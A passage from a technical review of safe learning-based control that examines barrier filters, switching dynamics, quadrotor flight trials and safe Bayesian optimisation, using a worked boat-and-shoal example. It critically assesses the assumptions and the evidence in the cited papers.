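The formula has a simple explanation. When x is large compared with the noise, the last step reveals which regime was active. Suppose it was A₁. The next multiplier will be A₁ with probability 1 − p and A₂ with probability p, and the controller has to choose u before it finds out. The best it can do is cancel the average of the two. The multiplier that remains has mean zero and variance

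v = (A₂ − A₁)²·p(1 − p).

Each step multiplies the mean square of x by v and adds the variance of the noise. If the regimes differ by 3 and p = 0.1, then v = 0.81, and the mean square settles at about 5.3 times that variance. If p = 0.5 instead, then v = 2.25, and the mean square more than doubles at every step.

The limit depends on how unpredictable the switching is rather than how frequent it is. The regimes can differ by 10 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, because the next regime is easy to predict when the system almost never switches or switches at almost every step. The controller does worst at p = 0.5, where the last regime gives no information about the next.

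A bounded mean square still allows occasional large excursions, so the state may leave a safe set even below the limit. The condition places no restriction on the boat's sluice, because the changing current adds to the boat's speed instead of multiplying its position. With a strong enough engine, the position stays bounded however often the sluice opens, but whether the boat hits the shoal depends on how quickly its controller responds.

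### The time available after a jump

Suppose the boat is 0.5 m from the shoal, with an estimated current of −0.3 m/s and an error bound of 0.2. The filter requires u ≥ −x + 0.5, and a captain who keeps heading for the shoal gets exactly this minimum. Now the current drops to −1.3 m/s everywhere. Until the filter changes its estimate or its error bound, the boat moves at

ẋ = (−x + 0.5) − 1.3 = −x − 0.8.

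The 0.8 is the part of the change that the error bound doesn't cover. The solution is

x(t) = 1.3·exp(−t) − 0.8,

which reaches zero at t = ln(1 + 0.5/0.8), or about 0.49 seconds. Within that time the controller has to notice the change, correct the filter and get the engine to respond.

For a general starting distance x₀, rate γ and uncovered change Δ, the time to violation is

(1/γ)·ln(1 + γx₀/Δ).

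Starting further out gives the boat more time, but the time grows more slowly than the distance because the filter allows a faster approach at greater distances. With Δ = 0.8, a boat that starts at 2 m has 1.25 seconds. One that starts at 10 m, twenty times the original distance, has 2.6 seconds, which is only about five times as long as the original time.

Engine limits can make the deadline earlier. An engine that can reach 1.4 m/s can hold the boat against the new current. But if the corrected filter still uses an error bound of 0.2, it requires u ≥ −x + 1.5, which this engine can deliver only at 0.1 m or more from the edge. The boat passes that point after 0.37 seconds.

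### What fast detection saves

The engineer could avoid the deadline by permanently raising the error bound from 0.2 to 1.0. The boat would then be safe from a drop to −1.3 m/s without having to detect it, but in the normal current it would settle 1 m from the shoal instead of 0.2 m.

Detection offers a cheaper option if it always succeeds within some time T. The engineer keeps the bound at 0.2 but shrinks the safe set by a margin m, so that the filter uses x − m in place of x. If the boat is at the edge of the shrunken set when the current changes, it goes beyond that edge by at most

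(Δ/γ)·(1 − exp(−γT))

before the filter is correct again. A margin of this size is therefore enough for one jump. With T = 0.1 seconds it is 8 cm, and the boat can settle 28 cm from the shoal. As T grows, the margin approaches Δ/γ = 0.8 m, which is the cost of the permanent bound.

After the correction, the boat moves back towards the shrunken set gradually. If the current returns to normal and then drops again too soon, the second breach adds to what remains of the first. If harmful jumps are at least τ seconds apart and τ is longer than T, dividing the margin by 1 − exp(−γτ) makes it large enough for any number of such jumps. The table gives the margins for Δ = 0.8 and γ = 1.

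| Time to correct the filter | One jump | A jump every 2 s | A jump every 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.08 m | 0.09 m | 0.12 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.31 m | 0.36 m | 0.50 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.62 m | 0.72 m | 0.80 m |

In the last entry, the current changes again before the controller has finished correcting for the previous change, so detecting the change doesn't help. Like the adaptive margin for a jump in θ, these margins require a known limit on the size of the jump. They also assume that the engine is strong enough to do what the corrected filter requires.

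The boat's controller can detect a sudden change quickly when its readings are accurate. If readings have an error of up to 0.05 m/s, they should lie within 0.25 m/s of the estimate as long as the error bound holds, so a change of 1 m/s shows up within one or two readings. Smaller changes that stay within the error bound do no harm. Detection takes longer if each reading has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The controller could then average n readings and declare a change when the average is more than 0.5 m/s from the old value. To keep both false alarms and misses at the three-sigma level, the standard deviation of the average, 0.5/√n, must be a third of the 0.5 m/s threshold, so n = 9. At ten readings a second, this takes 0.9 seconds, and the boat runs aground before then.

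### Regret guarantees

*Change Point Detection Approach for Online Control* (Muthirayan, Du and colleagues, 2022) studies linear systems whose unknown dynamics change from time to time. It measures success by regret, the total cost of running the controller minus the cost of the best policy in some class, chosen with hindsight. The controller adds small random test signals to its inputs and fits a separate model to each test period. When two of these models differ by more than a threshold, it declares a change and restarts its main estimator with fresh data.

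With Γ changes in K steps, the regret is of order Γ^(1/5)·K^(4/5), up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per step falls towards zero if the proportion of steps with changes does too. An earlier method used for comparison needs Γ to grow more slowly than K^(1/3).

The best length for a test period is about K^(4/5)/Γ^(4/5) steps. For 100,000 steps and 10 changes, that is about 1,600 steps, or 160 seconds at ten readings a second. The controller can declare a change only at the end of a test period, so it could miss the boat's deadline by more than two minutes. Regret can still be low despite this delay. The number of changes times the length of a test period is exactly Γ^(1/5)·K^(4/5), so the regret bound allows the controller to use the wrong model for a whole test period after every change.

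The theorem also assumes that the system is stable without control and that the controller observes each disturbance after it occurs. It places no limits on the state. An engineer could add a large penalty for entering the shoal, but regret is still summed over the whole run, so good performance later can make up for a grounding.

### Stability with a minimum time between switches

*Online learning of data-driven controllers for unknown switched linear systems* (Rotulo, De Persis and Tesi, 2021) presents a controller that keeps a fixed number of recent samples and automatically discards older ones. It recalculates its feedback rule from these samples at every step, without first building a model, and adds a small signal when necessary to keep the data informative.

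For a while after a switch, the samples come from both the old and the new dynamics. During this period the feedback rule may be wrong, and Rotulo and colleagues guarantee only that it stays bounded, which limits how fast the state can grow. Once all the samples come from the new dynamics, the controller is the optimal one for a standard quadratic cost, apart from the small added signal. The system is exponentially stable if the time between switches, called the dwell time, is long enough for the later decay to outweigh the earlier growth.

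For example, suppose the controller keeps 15 samples, and the state can grow by 20% per step while the samples are mixed, then shrinks by 10% per step. The formula requires a dwell time of at least 41 steps. In the first 15 steps, the state may grow to 15 times its size, which a stability theorem permits as long as the state shrinks afterwards.

In their simulation of an F-18 aircraft that changes speed and altitude, collecting 15 samples takes 1.5 seconds. In a second simulation, with faults in an aircraft engine, the controller keeps 21 samples, and the state visibly grows after each fault until the controller has replaced all of them. Both simulations use noise-free data. Larger systems also need more samples. By their formula, a quadrotor with twelve states and four inputs needs at least 127, which take 1.27 seconds to collect at 100 samples a second, more than twice as long as the boat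 would take to run aground.

Dwell-time conditions, which require a system to stay in each regime for a minimum time, are common in this field, but they can be enforced only when someone controls the switching. *A Mode-wise Adaptive Observer for Autonomous Switched Nonlinear Systems* (2026) imposes such a condition and uses a separate estimator for each regime. In its medical example, the switches are changes of therapy, so a doctor can respect the condition, but it can't be enforced for a sudden failure such as a tyre burst.

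*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) applies the condition to its algorithm's own switching between controllers. Suppose that, disturbances aside, each controller running for t steps would reduce the state to at most κρᵗ times its initial size. The algorithm waits more than log κ/log(1/ρ) steps between switches, so κρᵗ falls below 1 before each switch and the state stays bounded. With κ = 5 and ρ = 0.9, the shortest wait is 16 steps.

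This rule prevents the instability that switching too often can cause, but it can also delay an urgent switch. At ten steps a second, a boat that had just changed controllers when the sluice opened would have to keep the wrong one for up to 1.6 seconds. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates the minimum dwell time for each pair of successive regimes from the data collected so far. There too, the algorithm determines when the system moves to the next regime, so the method does not cover unannounced changes.

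### A barrier filter for sudden changes

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) addresses sudden changes and safety together. Its filter uses a fixed set of candidate models. At every step, it adds up each model's squared prediction errors over the last W steps and keeps the models whose totals are within a tolerance of the lowest. It then chooses an input that satisfies the barrier condition for every model it kept. Once W measurements have been taken after a change, data from before the change no longer affect which models the filter keeps.

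Suppose the boat has three candidate currents, −0.3, −0.8 and −1.3 m/s, and that W = 5. The current has been −0.3 m/s for some time when it drops to −1.3 m/s. The readings are exact, and each error of 1 m/s adds 1 to the total. The totals then change as follows.

| New readings | Total for −0.3 | Total for −0.8 | Total for −1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 3 |
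| 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 1 |

With zero tolerance, the filter uses only the best model. It switches to −0.8 after two readings and to the correct −1.3 after four, or 0.4 seconds at ten readings a second. A boat that was 0.5 m from the shoal at the jump comes within 10 cm of it and stays safe, but one that was 0.3 m away ends up 4 cm inside it.

With a tolerance of 2, the filter takes the −1.3 model into account after only two readings. But it also guards against −0.8 m/s in normal conditions, which keeps the boat half a metre from the shoal. A shorter window would also speed up the response, but cause more mistakes when the readings are noisy. Other ways of discounting old data, such as deleting a Gaussian process's oldest readings or giving recent errors more weight, as in *Neural Barriers*, involve a similar trade-off.

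AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant under three main conditions. At every step, the collection must contain a model that is at least as pessimistic about h as the true dynamics, the tolerance must be large enough to keep that model, and some allowed input must satisfy the filter. The proof does not require the system to stay in a regime for any minimum time or the collection to contain the true dynamics.

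The condition on the tolerance is hard to meet at the moment of the jump. All the data then still fit the old current best, and the −1.3 model has a total of 5 against 0 for the best model. The tolerance must therefore be at least 5 for the theorem to apply, but in normal conditions a tolerance of 5 keeps all three models all the time, which makes the filter the same as one with a permanent worst-case bound. AL-Sunni and colleagues acknowledge that the controller cannot determine how large the tolerance has to be, and they choose it by experiment. A smaller tolerance may still be safe in practice if the boat is far enough out, but the theorem doesn't cover the first few steps after the jump.

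The theorem needs a further condition when the input affects h only after a delay, as when the engine controls the boat's acceleration. The filter then has to keep a second quantity from becoming negative. For the boat, this quantity is its distance from the shoal plus its speed over the ground. If the current drops by 1 m/s, the quantity falls by 1 at once, before any controller can act. For a stationary boat 0.5 m from the shoal, it would fall from 0.5 to −0.5. The theorem therefore assumes that no change of regime can by itself make such a quantity negative. This assumption limits the size of the jumps the theorem covers near the edge, however quickly the filter learns.

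## Simulations and robot trials

Sensor noise, delays and forces that no theorem in this field includes partly determine how far a real machine strays from the safe set. The flight trials in *Neural Barriers* measured how far one small aircraft strayed.

### Flights in fan wind

The researchers flew a 38-gram quadrotor in front of three box fans that produced a 7.6 m/s wind. The quadrotor had to follow a figure of eight around two obstacles and stay at least 1 m horizontally from the centre of each. The requested path came within 0.8 m of both centres, so the filter had to intervene on every lap. A lap took 25 seconds, and the plotted flights last 150 seconds. Cameras tracked the quadrotor's position and a laptop computed its commands, both 120 times a second. Each controller's results are averages over five flights.

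There were two kinds of baseline, a robust filter and an adaptive filter. The robust filter estimates a bound on the residual from the flight data and guards against the worst case within that bound, without learning the residual's shape. The adaptive filter fits the unknown constants in a formula that describes the wind as either a constant force or a force proportional to position.

The learned filter came in four versions. Two started with an untrained network and collected data before the first training, one for 4.2 seconds (500 readings) and the other for 20 seconds (2,400 readings). The other two, stage 1 and stage 2, used networks trained before the flight. The stage 1 network was trained on data from 150 seconds of flight under the robust filter. The stage 2 network was trained on the same data plus another 150 seconds flown with the stage 1 network.

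| Controller | Lowest h | Time with h < 0 | Average distance (m) | Settled distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no wind | 0.07 | 0.00% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Robust | 0.02 | 0.06% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Adaptive, force depends on position | −0.11 | 53.14% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Adaptive, constant force | −0.14 | 53.01% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Learned online, short warm-up | −0.23 | 1.43% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Learned online, long warm-up | −0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
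| Learned offline, stage 1 | −0.03 | 0.41% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Learned offline, stage 2 | −0.05 | 1.38% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The first column gives the smallest h in a flight, and the second gives the share of the flight spent too close to an obstacle. Both are averages over five flights. The value h is the squared distance from an obstacle's centre minus 1, so −0.23 means that the quadrotor was 0.88 m from the centre, or 12 cm too close. With the robust filter, the average smallest h is positive, but the quadrotor still spent some time too close, so h must have fallen below zero in at least one flight.

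The third column is the average distance from the edge of the forbidden zone, and the fourth is the same average without the start of the run. Both seem to count 6 cm inside the zone the same as 6 cm outside. In the paper's simulations, one adaptive filter was inside an obstacle 94% of the time and still had an average distance of +0.21 m. A small distance is therefore a good result only when the time spent inside the zone is also small.

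In the wind, the learned filters let the quadrotor fly 12 to 18 cm from the edge on average, compared with 27 cm for the robust filter, but the time in violation rose from about a tenth of a second per flight to between 0.6 and 2 seconds. The long warm-up did better than the short one on every measure. The extra offline training brought the quadrotor 2 cm closer and more than tripled its time in violation, though with five flights each, this difference could be due to chance.

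The adaptive filters let the quadrotor into the forbidden zone 53% of the time, but their deepest breaches averaged only 6 to 7 cm, about half as deep as those of the short warm-up. A quadrotor that follows the edge of the zone with small errors on both sides is inside it about half the time. Widening the zone by 8 cm for these filters would probably have prevented most of the violations, and the quadrotor would still have flown about as close as under the learned filters. The researchers did not try this, and an engineer would know that 8 cm was enough only after seeing the flights.

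### Breaches and the 90% guarantee

The offline flights spent 0.41% and 1.38% of the time in violation, according to the paper's table, although the paper promises safety "at all time" in its abstract and describes these flights as safe throughout in its text.

Formally, the researchers claim only that the error bound they set in flight should contain the true residual with a probability of at least 90% at each moment. The violation rate of 1.43%, though well below 10%, does not confirm this claim, because it measures how often the system left the safe set, not how often the bound failed. Most failures of the bound do no harm, but a few in a row at the edge of the safe set can cause a deep breach.

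The simulations show that coverage and safety are only loosely connected. The researchers aimed for 60% coverage and could check it because they had specified the disturbance themselves. The bound contained the true residual between 57% and 82% of the time, depending on the case, yet the simulated robot never left the safe set. The true residual is unknown in flight, so the table has no column for coverage, and the flights cannot confirm the 90% coverage.

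Some of the breaches in flight probably had causes that no bound on the residual can account for. The robust filter also briefly let the quadrotor into the unsafe region, and all the controllers had to estimate velocity from position and hold each command until the next one. The researchers smoothed both the measured and the predicted residual before comparing them. This removes sensor noise but may also remove short gusts, which would make the error bound too small.

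The theorem's bound, which has four Lipschitz constants, was tested only in simulation. The simulated robot obeys acceleration commands directly. It is told to follow a circle that lies inside a sphere of 3 m radius, but it has to stay outside the sphere. A disturbance pulled the robot towards the centre, pushed it away, or alternated between the two as a sine wave with a period of about six seconds. Each result is an average over ten runs at 100 control steps a second.

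Under the alternating disturbance, the tuned adaptive filter was unsafe 42.5% of the time. The robust filter, which does not learn, was always safe and settled 1.6 m from the sphere. The learned filter was also always safe. It settled 0.18 m away with the bound used in flight, but 2.7 m away with the theorem's bound, so the version with a proof was more cautious than the robust filter. Under the steady pull, the version with a proof settled at 1.1 m, closer than the robust filter, which again settled at 1.6 m.

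### The same aircraft without an error bound

The November 2025 predecessor, *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, used the same kind of quadrotor and a similar network, but its filter treated the network's prediction as exact. The quadrotor had to follow a circle of 0.8 m radius and stay 1 m from its centre while a tower fan blew across part of the path at 18 km/h. The results are averages over ten runs and include only the stretches where the wind had a strong effect.

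Over the whole flight, the quadrotor was less safe with a filter that learned in flight than with one that ignored the wind. It violated the safety constraint 35.3% of the time with the online learner and 31.1% with the filter that ignored the wind. The online learner's breaches were also the deepest of any method, averaging 33 cm, compared with 19 cm for the filter that ignored the wind. Learning did improve the later part of the flight, where the average distance from the edge was 4 cm instead of 8 cm. Two adaptive filters had violation rates of 45% and 47%, and a network trained beforehand had a rate of 15.9%.

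The path, the fans and the way of counting all changed for the 2026 flights, so the drop from 35.3% to 1.43% or less is not a clean comparison. The simulations are more alike. Under the same alternating disturbance, the online learner was in violation 52.3% of the time without an error bound and never with one, although the researchers also raised γ from 2 to 3 between the papers. The average distance after the first 20 seconds rose from 0.04 to 0.18 m. Most of the gain in safety thus seems to come from the error bound, while the network makes that bound small enough to be useful.

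In the 2025 paper, a control step took 2.35 milliseconds and a round of training took 1.33 seconds with the larger network, which the researchers used in flight. The adaptive filter needed 9.93 milliseconds per step with half a second of data and 51 milliseconds with ten seconds of data. Running 100 steps a second allows only 10 milliseconds per step, so the filter could use only a very short stretch of data.

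### A Gaussian process with a fixed number of readings

A Gaussian process has the same problem with growing data, because its predictions require the inverse of a matrix with one row per reading. In *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025) keep the number of readings fixed, at 100 in their simulations. Half are for predicting the residual near the current state, and the other half preserve what the model has learned about the rest of the state space.

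Each new reading joins the first half. The reading in that half with the least influence on the prediction at the current state then moves to the second half, which drops the reading that the kernel correlates most strongly with the whole collection. If the boat had thirty readings near 2 m and one at 5 m, it would drop one of the thirty. Gutierrez and Hoagg also update the inverse directly instead of recomputing it, so the work grows with the square of the number of readings instead of the cube, which is roughly 100 times less work for 100 readings.

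The method does not use a reading's age in these choices. It assumes that the residual never changes with time, and deletes data only to save computation. If someone opens a sluice, readings from before the change can therefore stay in the model indefinitely, especially those from waters the boat has not revisited.

Swapping one reading for another makes the estimate and the error bound jump, which would make the filter's command jump too. To prevent this, the controller moves smoothly from the old model to the new one. Suppose the boat's old estimate is −0.3 m/s with an error bound of 0.2, and the new one is −0.4 with a bound of 0.1. Halfway through the change, the filter uses −0.35 with a bound of 0.15. If both original bounds are valid, every such mixture is valid too, so the guarantee holds throughout the transition. The command changes continuously because it is a continuous function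 of the estimate and the bound.

In the simulations this refinement has almost no effect. The model changes every millisecond and the transition takes 0.1 milliseconds, but the controller also computes its command only once per millisecond and holds it in between. If the model changes at the same moment the command is computed, each command uses only the previous model, and the only effect is a delay of one step.

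The error bound is σ times

√(b² − zᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹z + p),

where b is an assumed limit on the kernel norm, ρ is the largest possible measurement error, p is the number of readings, and z and K are the readings and their kernel matrix as before. This bound holds with certainty. Gutierrez and Hoagg set b to 100 in both of their examples and do not derive the value. With p = 100, the multiplier can be as large as 100.5, nearly all of it due to b.

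No value of b is large enough for the first example, a pendulum with an unknown spring and unknown friction. The example uses the squared exponential kernel, under which a function with a finite norm can nowhere exceed that norm times the typical size s. When the pendulum is at rest, the residual is a cubic function of the angle, which grows without limit, so its norm is infinite. Considering only small angles does not make the norm finite, because functions in this kernel's space are analytic and their values at small angles determine all the others. The theorem therefore does not apply. The actual error still stayed within the computed bound throughout the plotted run, so the bound evidently has enough slack to cover this pendulum, but this is not evidence that the assumption holds.

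The pendulum had to stay within 45 degrees of upright while following a target that swung to 99% of that limit. In the second example, a 10-kilogram robot drove between four round obstacles and the walls of a room, with unknown drag and an unknown slope. Gutierrez and Hoagg simulated one starting state for each example and compared three arrangements:

- The filter and the controller that proposes the inputs both used the learned model.
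- Only the filter used it.
- Only the proposing controller used it, while the filter kept its initial estimate and its very large initial bound.

All three kept h at or above zero, but only the first followed its targets properly. With the initial bound, the pendulum missed its target near the limits, and the robot's filter never stopped intervening. In these examples, learning therefore improved performance but made no difference to safety. The paper includes no hardware tests or comparison with another method. The controller nominally ran 1,000 times a second, but the paper does not give computing times.

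### Test braking in a cruise-control simulation

The 2022 simulation by Castañeda and colleagues isolates the benefit of deliberate test inputs. A car starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another car that drives at a constant 14 m/s. The rear car tries to reach 24 m/s but must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the front car. Its mass and rolling resistance differ from those in the nominal model.

Five controllers drove the same scenario. One used the true dynamics and served as a reference. An ordinary barrier filter with the wrong model let the gap become too small. The full method, starting with no data, kept the car safe with occasional test braking. When it had informative data from the start, it kept the car safe without test braking.

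The remaining controller used the same Gaussian process and cone program and took readings at regular intervals, but never made test inputs. Without data on braking, the program became infeasible when the car had to slow down, and the gap became too small. This is good evidence that the test inputs matter, because the two controllers differ in nothing else. However, the comparison covers only one simulated trajectory per controller and includes no figures for computing time. The car ahead never changes speed, and the mass and resistance stay constant during the run.

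### How much weight the trials can bear

In all of these studies the disturbance is either constant or varies smoothly over time. The quadrotors met sharp changes as they flew into and out of the wind, but these changes depended on position and recurred on every lap. The training queue in the 2026 flights held about 60 seconds of data, or more than two laps, so the network could learn where the wind began. Neither flight paper describes switching a fan on or off, adding a payload or damaging a propeller during a flight. The trials therefore provide little evidence about disturbances that change suddenly over time. The fans also limited the wind's strength, which would not be limited in this way in a storm.

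There are too few runs to support claims about rare failures. If a controller completes ten independent runs without a violation, its true failure rate per run could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without a violation. The 18,000 control steps in a 150-second flight are not independent tests, because neighbouring steps share the same gust and the same network. Any bound on the failure rate would also apply only to similar flights in similar wind.

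The researchers also chose many settings using the same system they then tested. In *Neural Barriers* they set the coverage target to 60% in simulation, because a higher one made the robot too cautious at the start, and to 90% in flight to prevent collisions. They used four times as many neurons per layer in flight as in simulation, and found that a longer warm-up gave a steadier start. These choices are sensible, but another machine would need its own, which someone would have to find while the filter was still badly tuned. Such choices can matter a lot. In the adaptive baseline, a formula that worked well in simulation with one obstacle made the estimates diverge with several, however carefully the researchers tuned the gain.

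The flights are better evidence on practical questions. They show that a small aircraft's controller can train a network, update an error bound and solve the filter's optimisation fast enough to fly. In moderate wind, breaches of the safe set were typically centimetres deep and lasted a second or two in total. To learn about sudden changes in the dynamics, an experimenter would have to let the network settle in one wind, change the wind without warning while the quadrotor was at the edge of the safe set, and record the deepest breach over a few hundred repetitions.

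## Experiments in which the assumed constants are wrong

Nobody knows the true residual of a real machine, so a hardware trial cannot show whether the kernel norm assumed in a theorem was right. To study the effect of a wrong norm, researchers need artificial functions whose norm they have chosen. Such tests exist in safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a system by trial and error while avoiding unsafe settings. Engineers have used it to tune controllers and robots, and to adjust electrical brain stimulation in patients.

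### Tuning by trial with the same bounds

Suppose the boat's captain wants the smallest error bound e that keeps the boat off the shoal, and can find it only by trying values. With a current of −0.5 m/s and an estimate of zero, the boat settles e − 0.5 metres from the shoal's edge. The captain knows that e = 3 is safe, but a trial with e = 0.3 would put the boat 20 cm inside the shoal.

SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for such problems, fits a Gaussian process to the scores of past trials (here, the settling distances). It computes the lower bound μ − βσ at the settings it already permits and uses a Lipschitz constant to extend this bound to their neighbours. If the bound at a new setting is still above the safety limit, SafeOpt permits it too. It then considers the permitted settings that might be the best or might lead to new permitted ones, and tries the one whose score is most uncertain.

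The multiplier β comes from the same theorems that are used with barrier functions, and it needs the same bound B on the kernel norm. If |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) often fails when f is a score, a barrier filter that relies on the inequality for the current has the same problem. The rate of unsafe trials carries over less directly to barrier filters, because the boat can stay safe despite a failed bound when it is far from the edge of the safe region.

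### When β or the norm is too small

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, generated 100 random functions with a kernel norm of exactly 10, using a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set. They set β to 2 and checked whether the whole function lay within the resulting band.

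On average, the function left the band in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so the band must have failed nearly always for some functions and almost never for many others. According to the paper, the readings came from inputs between 0 and 1 but the check covered −2 to 2, so some of the failures may have occurred far from any reading.

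Setting β to 2 is common. Published versions of SafeOpt have used 2, 3 or 4, and Fiedler and colleagues know of none that calculated the value. In the formula they recommend, β is the norm plus a noise term, so it is above 10 for these functions. A β of 2 could be justified only for a norm below 2. Controllers that learn dynamics with Gaussian processes have the same problem. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, note that the bounds depend on quantities that are usually unknown, such as the largest possible norm, and that engineers typically choose the multiplier by rule of thumb. They still consider the resulting bounds very useful in practice.

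Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. Where the algorithm calculated β, they accepted a 1% risk that a run would include an unsafe trial. The last row of the table shows results for their replacement, which does not use B for safety. The final score is the value of the best setting found, scaled so that 0% is the safety limit and 100% is the true maximum.

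| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10, the true norm | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20, twice the true norm | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz bound only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

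With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs is below the accepted 1%, but for the worst function it was 13 times the accepted rate. The theorem applies to each function separately, so a low average doesn't show that the guarantee held. An engineer tuning a single machine can't tell whether it resembles the worst case. The paper's text presents the 28.62% and 13.38% as results for a single example, and only the table shows that this example was the worst of the hundred.

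With the true norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, although the accepted risk allowed 10,000. So even this fairly tight bound is cautious, and its caution kept nearly a third of the runs from starting. With B = 20, more than two thirds never started, so guessing a very large B is a poor remedy.

A correct norm does not prevent unsafe trials if the kernel is wrong. In another test, the length scale was four times too long, so the Gaussian process modeled the functions as much smoother than they were. The paper reports unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1%.

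A wrong norm does not always cause failure, because the bound may have enough slack, as in Gutierrez and Hoagg's pendulum simulation. The danger is greatest when an engineer chooses a small B to make the filter less restrictive.

### Why engineering knowledge does not give a norm

Fiedler and colleagues considered whether an engineer could find B using any of the many known formulas for the kernel norm. Some formulas give the norm as the limit of quantities calculated from more and more values of the function. These formulas need exact values, and any finite number of values yields only a lower bound. Other formulas give the norm as a weighted sum of basic shapes or as an integral over frequencies. These show what the norm penalises, but to use them an engineer would have to know the strength of every high-frequency component of the residual.

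Engineers tend to know limits on an unknown function's size and slope. The boat's captain may be certain of both limits for the current, but a current within them can still have an infinite norm under the boat's kernel if its slope changes abruptly at some point.

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently derive a numerical upper bound on the norm from realistic assumptions, except in trivial cases. They suggest that the problem has received little attention because most other kernel methods don't need the number. The proof for an image classifier, for example, may require the norm to be finite, but the program never uses its value. SafeOpt, by contrast, needs the bound B before the first trial, and the engineer can't tune B because each tuning run could be unsafe.

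Engineers can tune β by experiment where an occasional crash does little damage. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt has worked well in several applications, but they think it produces cautious behaviour in practice rather than guaranteed safety.

### Relying on a Lipschitz bound alone

Their replacement, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Suppose a trial at a setting x₁ gives the score y, the measurement error is at most E, and L is a valid Lipschitz constant for the score. The algorithm permits another setting x if

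y − E − L·|x − x₁| ≥ safety limit.

This applies the boat's Lipschitz error bound to a score instead of a current, so the setting is guaranteed to be safe if L and E are correct. The Gaussian process only determines which permitted setting to try next, so a poor β can waste trials without making any of them unsafe.

In the captain's problem, the trial with e = 3 puts the boat 2.5 m from the edge. If the distance measurement is accurate to 0.1 m, the boat is at least 2.4 m away, so with L = 1 the algorithm permits every e down to 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. At e = 0.6 the boat settles 0.1 m from the edge, still outside the shoal. If the captain had assumed L = 0.5, the algorithm would have permitted e = 0, which puts the boat 0.5 m inside the shoal.

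Fiedler and colleagues did not run a test of this kind. They calculated L by evaluating each test function on a fine grid and then added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. The zero in the last row of the table therefore confirms a theorem in a setting where they had ensured that its assumptions held. They tested SafeOpt with a norm that was four times too small, but did not test LoSBO with a Lipschitz constant that was too small by the same factor. The comparison does show that LoSBO finds better settings than SafeOpt when L is right, even when SafeOpt has both the right L and the right norm.

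LoSBO has not been proven to explore well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to do so in some unusual cases. Their safety argument also covers some functions that have no Lipschitz constant, because L times the distance can be replaced by any continuous, increasing function of the distance that starts at zero. For example, the square root of the distance would cover a current that varies like √x near the edge. Jumps are still excluded, because no such function allows a change over zero distance.

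### A spike between the readings

Suppose a survey has measured the current without error every 10 cm, from 5 cm inside the edge of the shoal outward. Every reading is −0.5 m/s. A constant current fits all of them, and its Lipschitz constant is zero.

Every reading also fits a current that is −0.5 m/s everywhere except within one centimetre of the edge, where it strengthens linearly to −3 m/s at the edge. Its Lipschitz constant is 2.5/0.01 = 250 m/s per metre. If the filter assumes a constant current and no error, it lets the boat into the last centimetre, and the boat crosses the edge at 2.5 m/s.

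A spike half as wide would have a constant of 500, and there is no limit to how narrow a spike could be. So whatever L the captain proposes, some current fits every reading but has a larger constant. The same applies to the norm. For the boat's kernel, any function that changes by 2.5 m/s within a centimetre has a norm of at least 500, and a narrower spike has a larger one. Taking more readings shrinks the gaps where a spike could go undetected, but never eliminates them.

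Readings can therefore prove that L or B is too small but can't prove that either is large enough. For example, *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) estimates L as the steepest slope between any two readings, after allowing for noise. This estimate cannot exceed the true constant, and for the boat's survey it is zero.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) adds a margin to its estimate of L. It fits a probability distribution to the steepest slope from each of several batches of samples, estimates the distribution's upper limit, and sets L to the upper end of a confidence interval for that limit. A higher confidence level gives a larger L and more cautious plans. But the fit uses only the slopes in the samples, and in the boat's survey those are all zero.

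Statements about probability are possible if something limits how narrow the spike can be. In a ten-metre stretch that includes the edge, the spike is 2 cm wide and covers 0.2% of the distance. About 1,500 readings at random positions would give a 95% chance that at least one falls inside it. If the spike could be only a millimetre wide, the captain would need about 30,000. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) proves a general result of this type under extra assumptions about the function and the sampling. With n random samples of q inputs, the chance that the estimate misses the true constant by more than δ is at most

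3·exp(−nκδ^(2q−1)),

where κ is a constant that depends on q. For δ = 0.5 and the same κ, going from one input to twelve would multiply the number of samples needed by about four million.

Random sampling also requires measurements throughout the region, including places the filter is meant to avoid. Fiedler and colleagues therefore reject estimates of L when safety must hold from the start, because every measurement used for them must already be safe.

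### Estimating the norm from data

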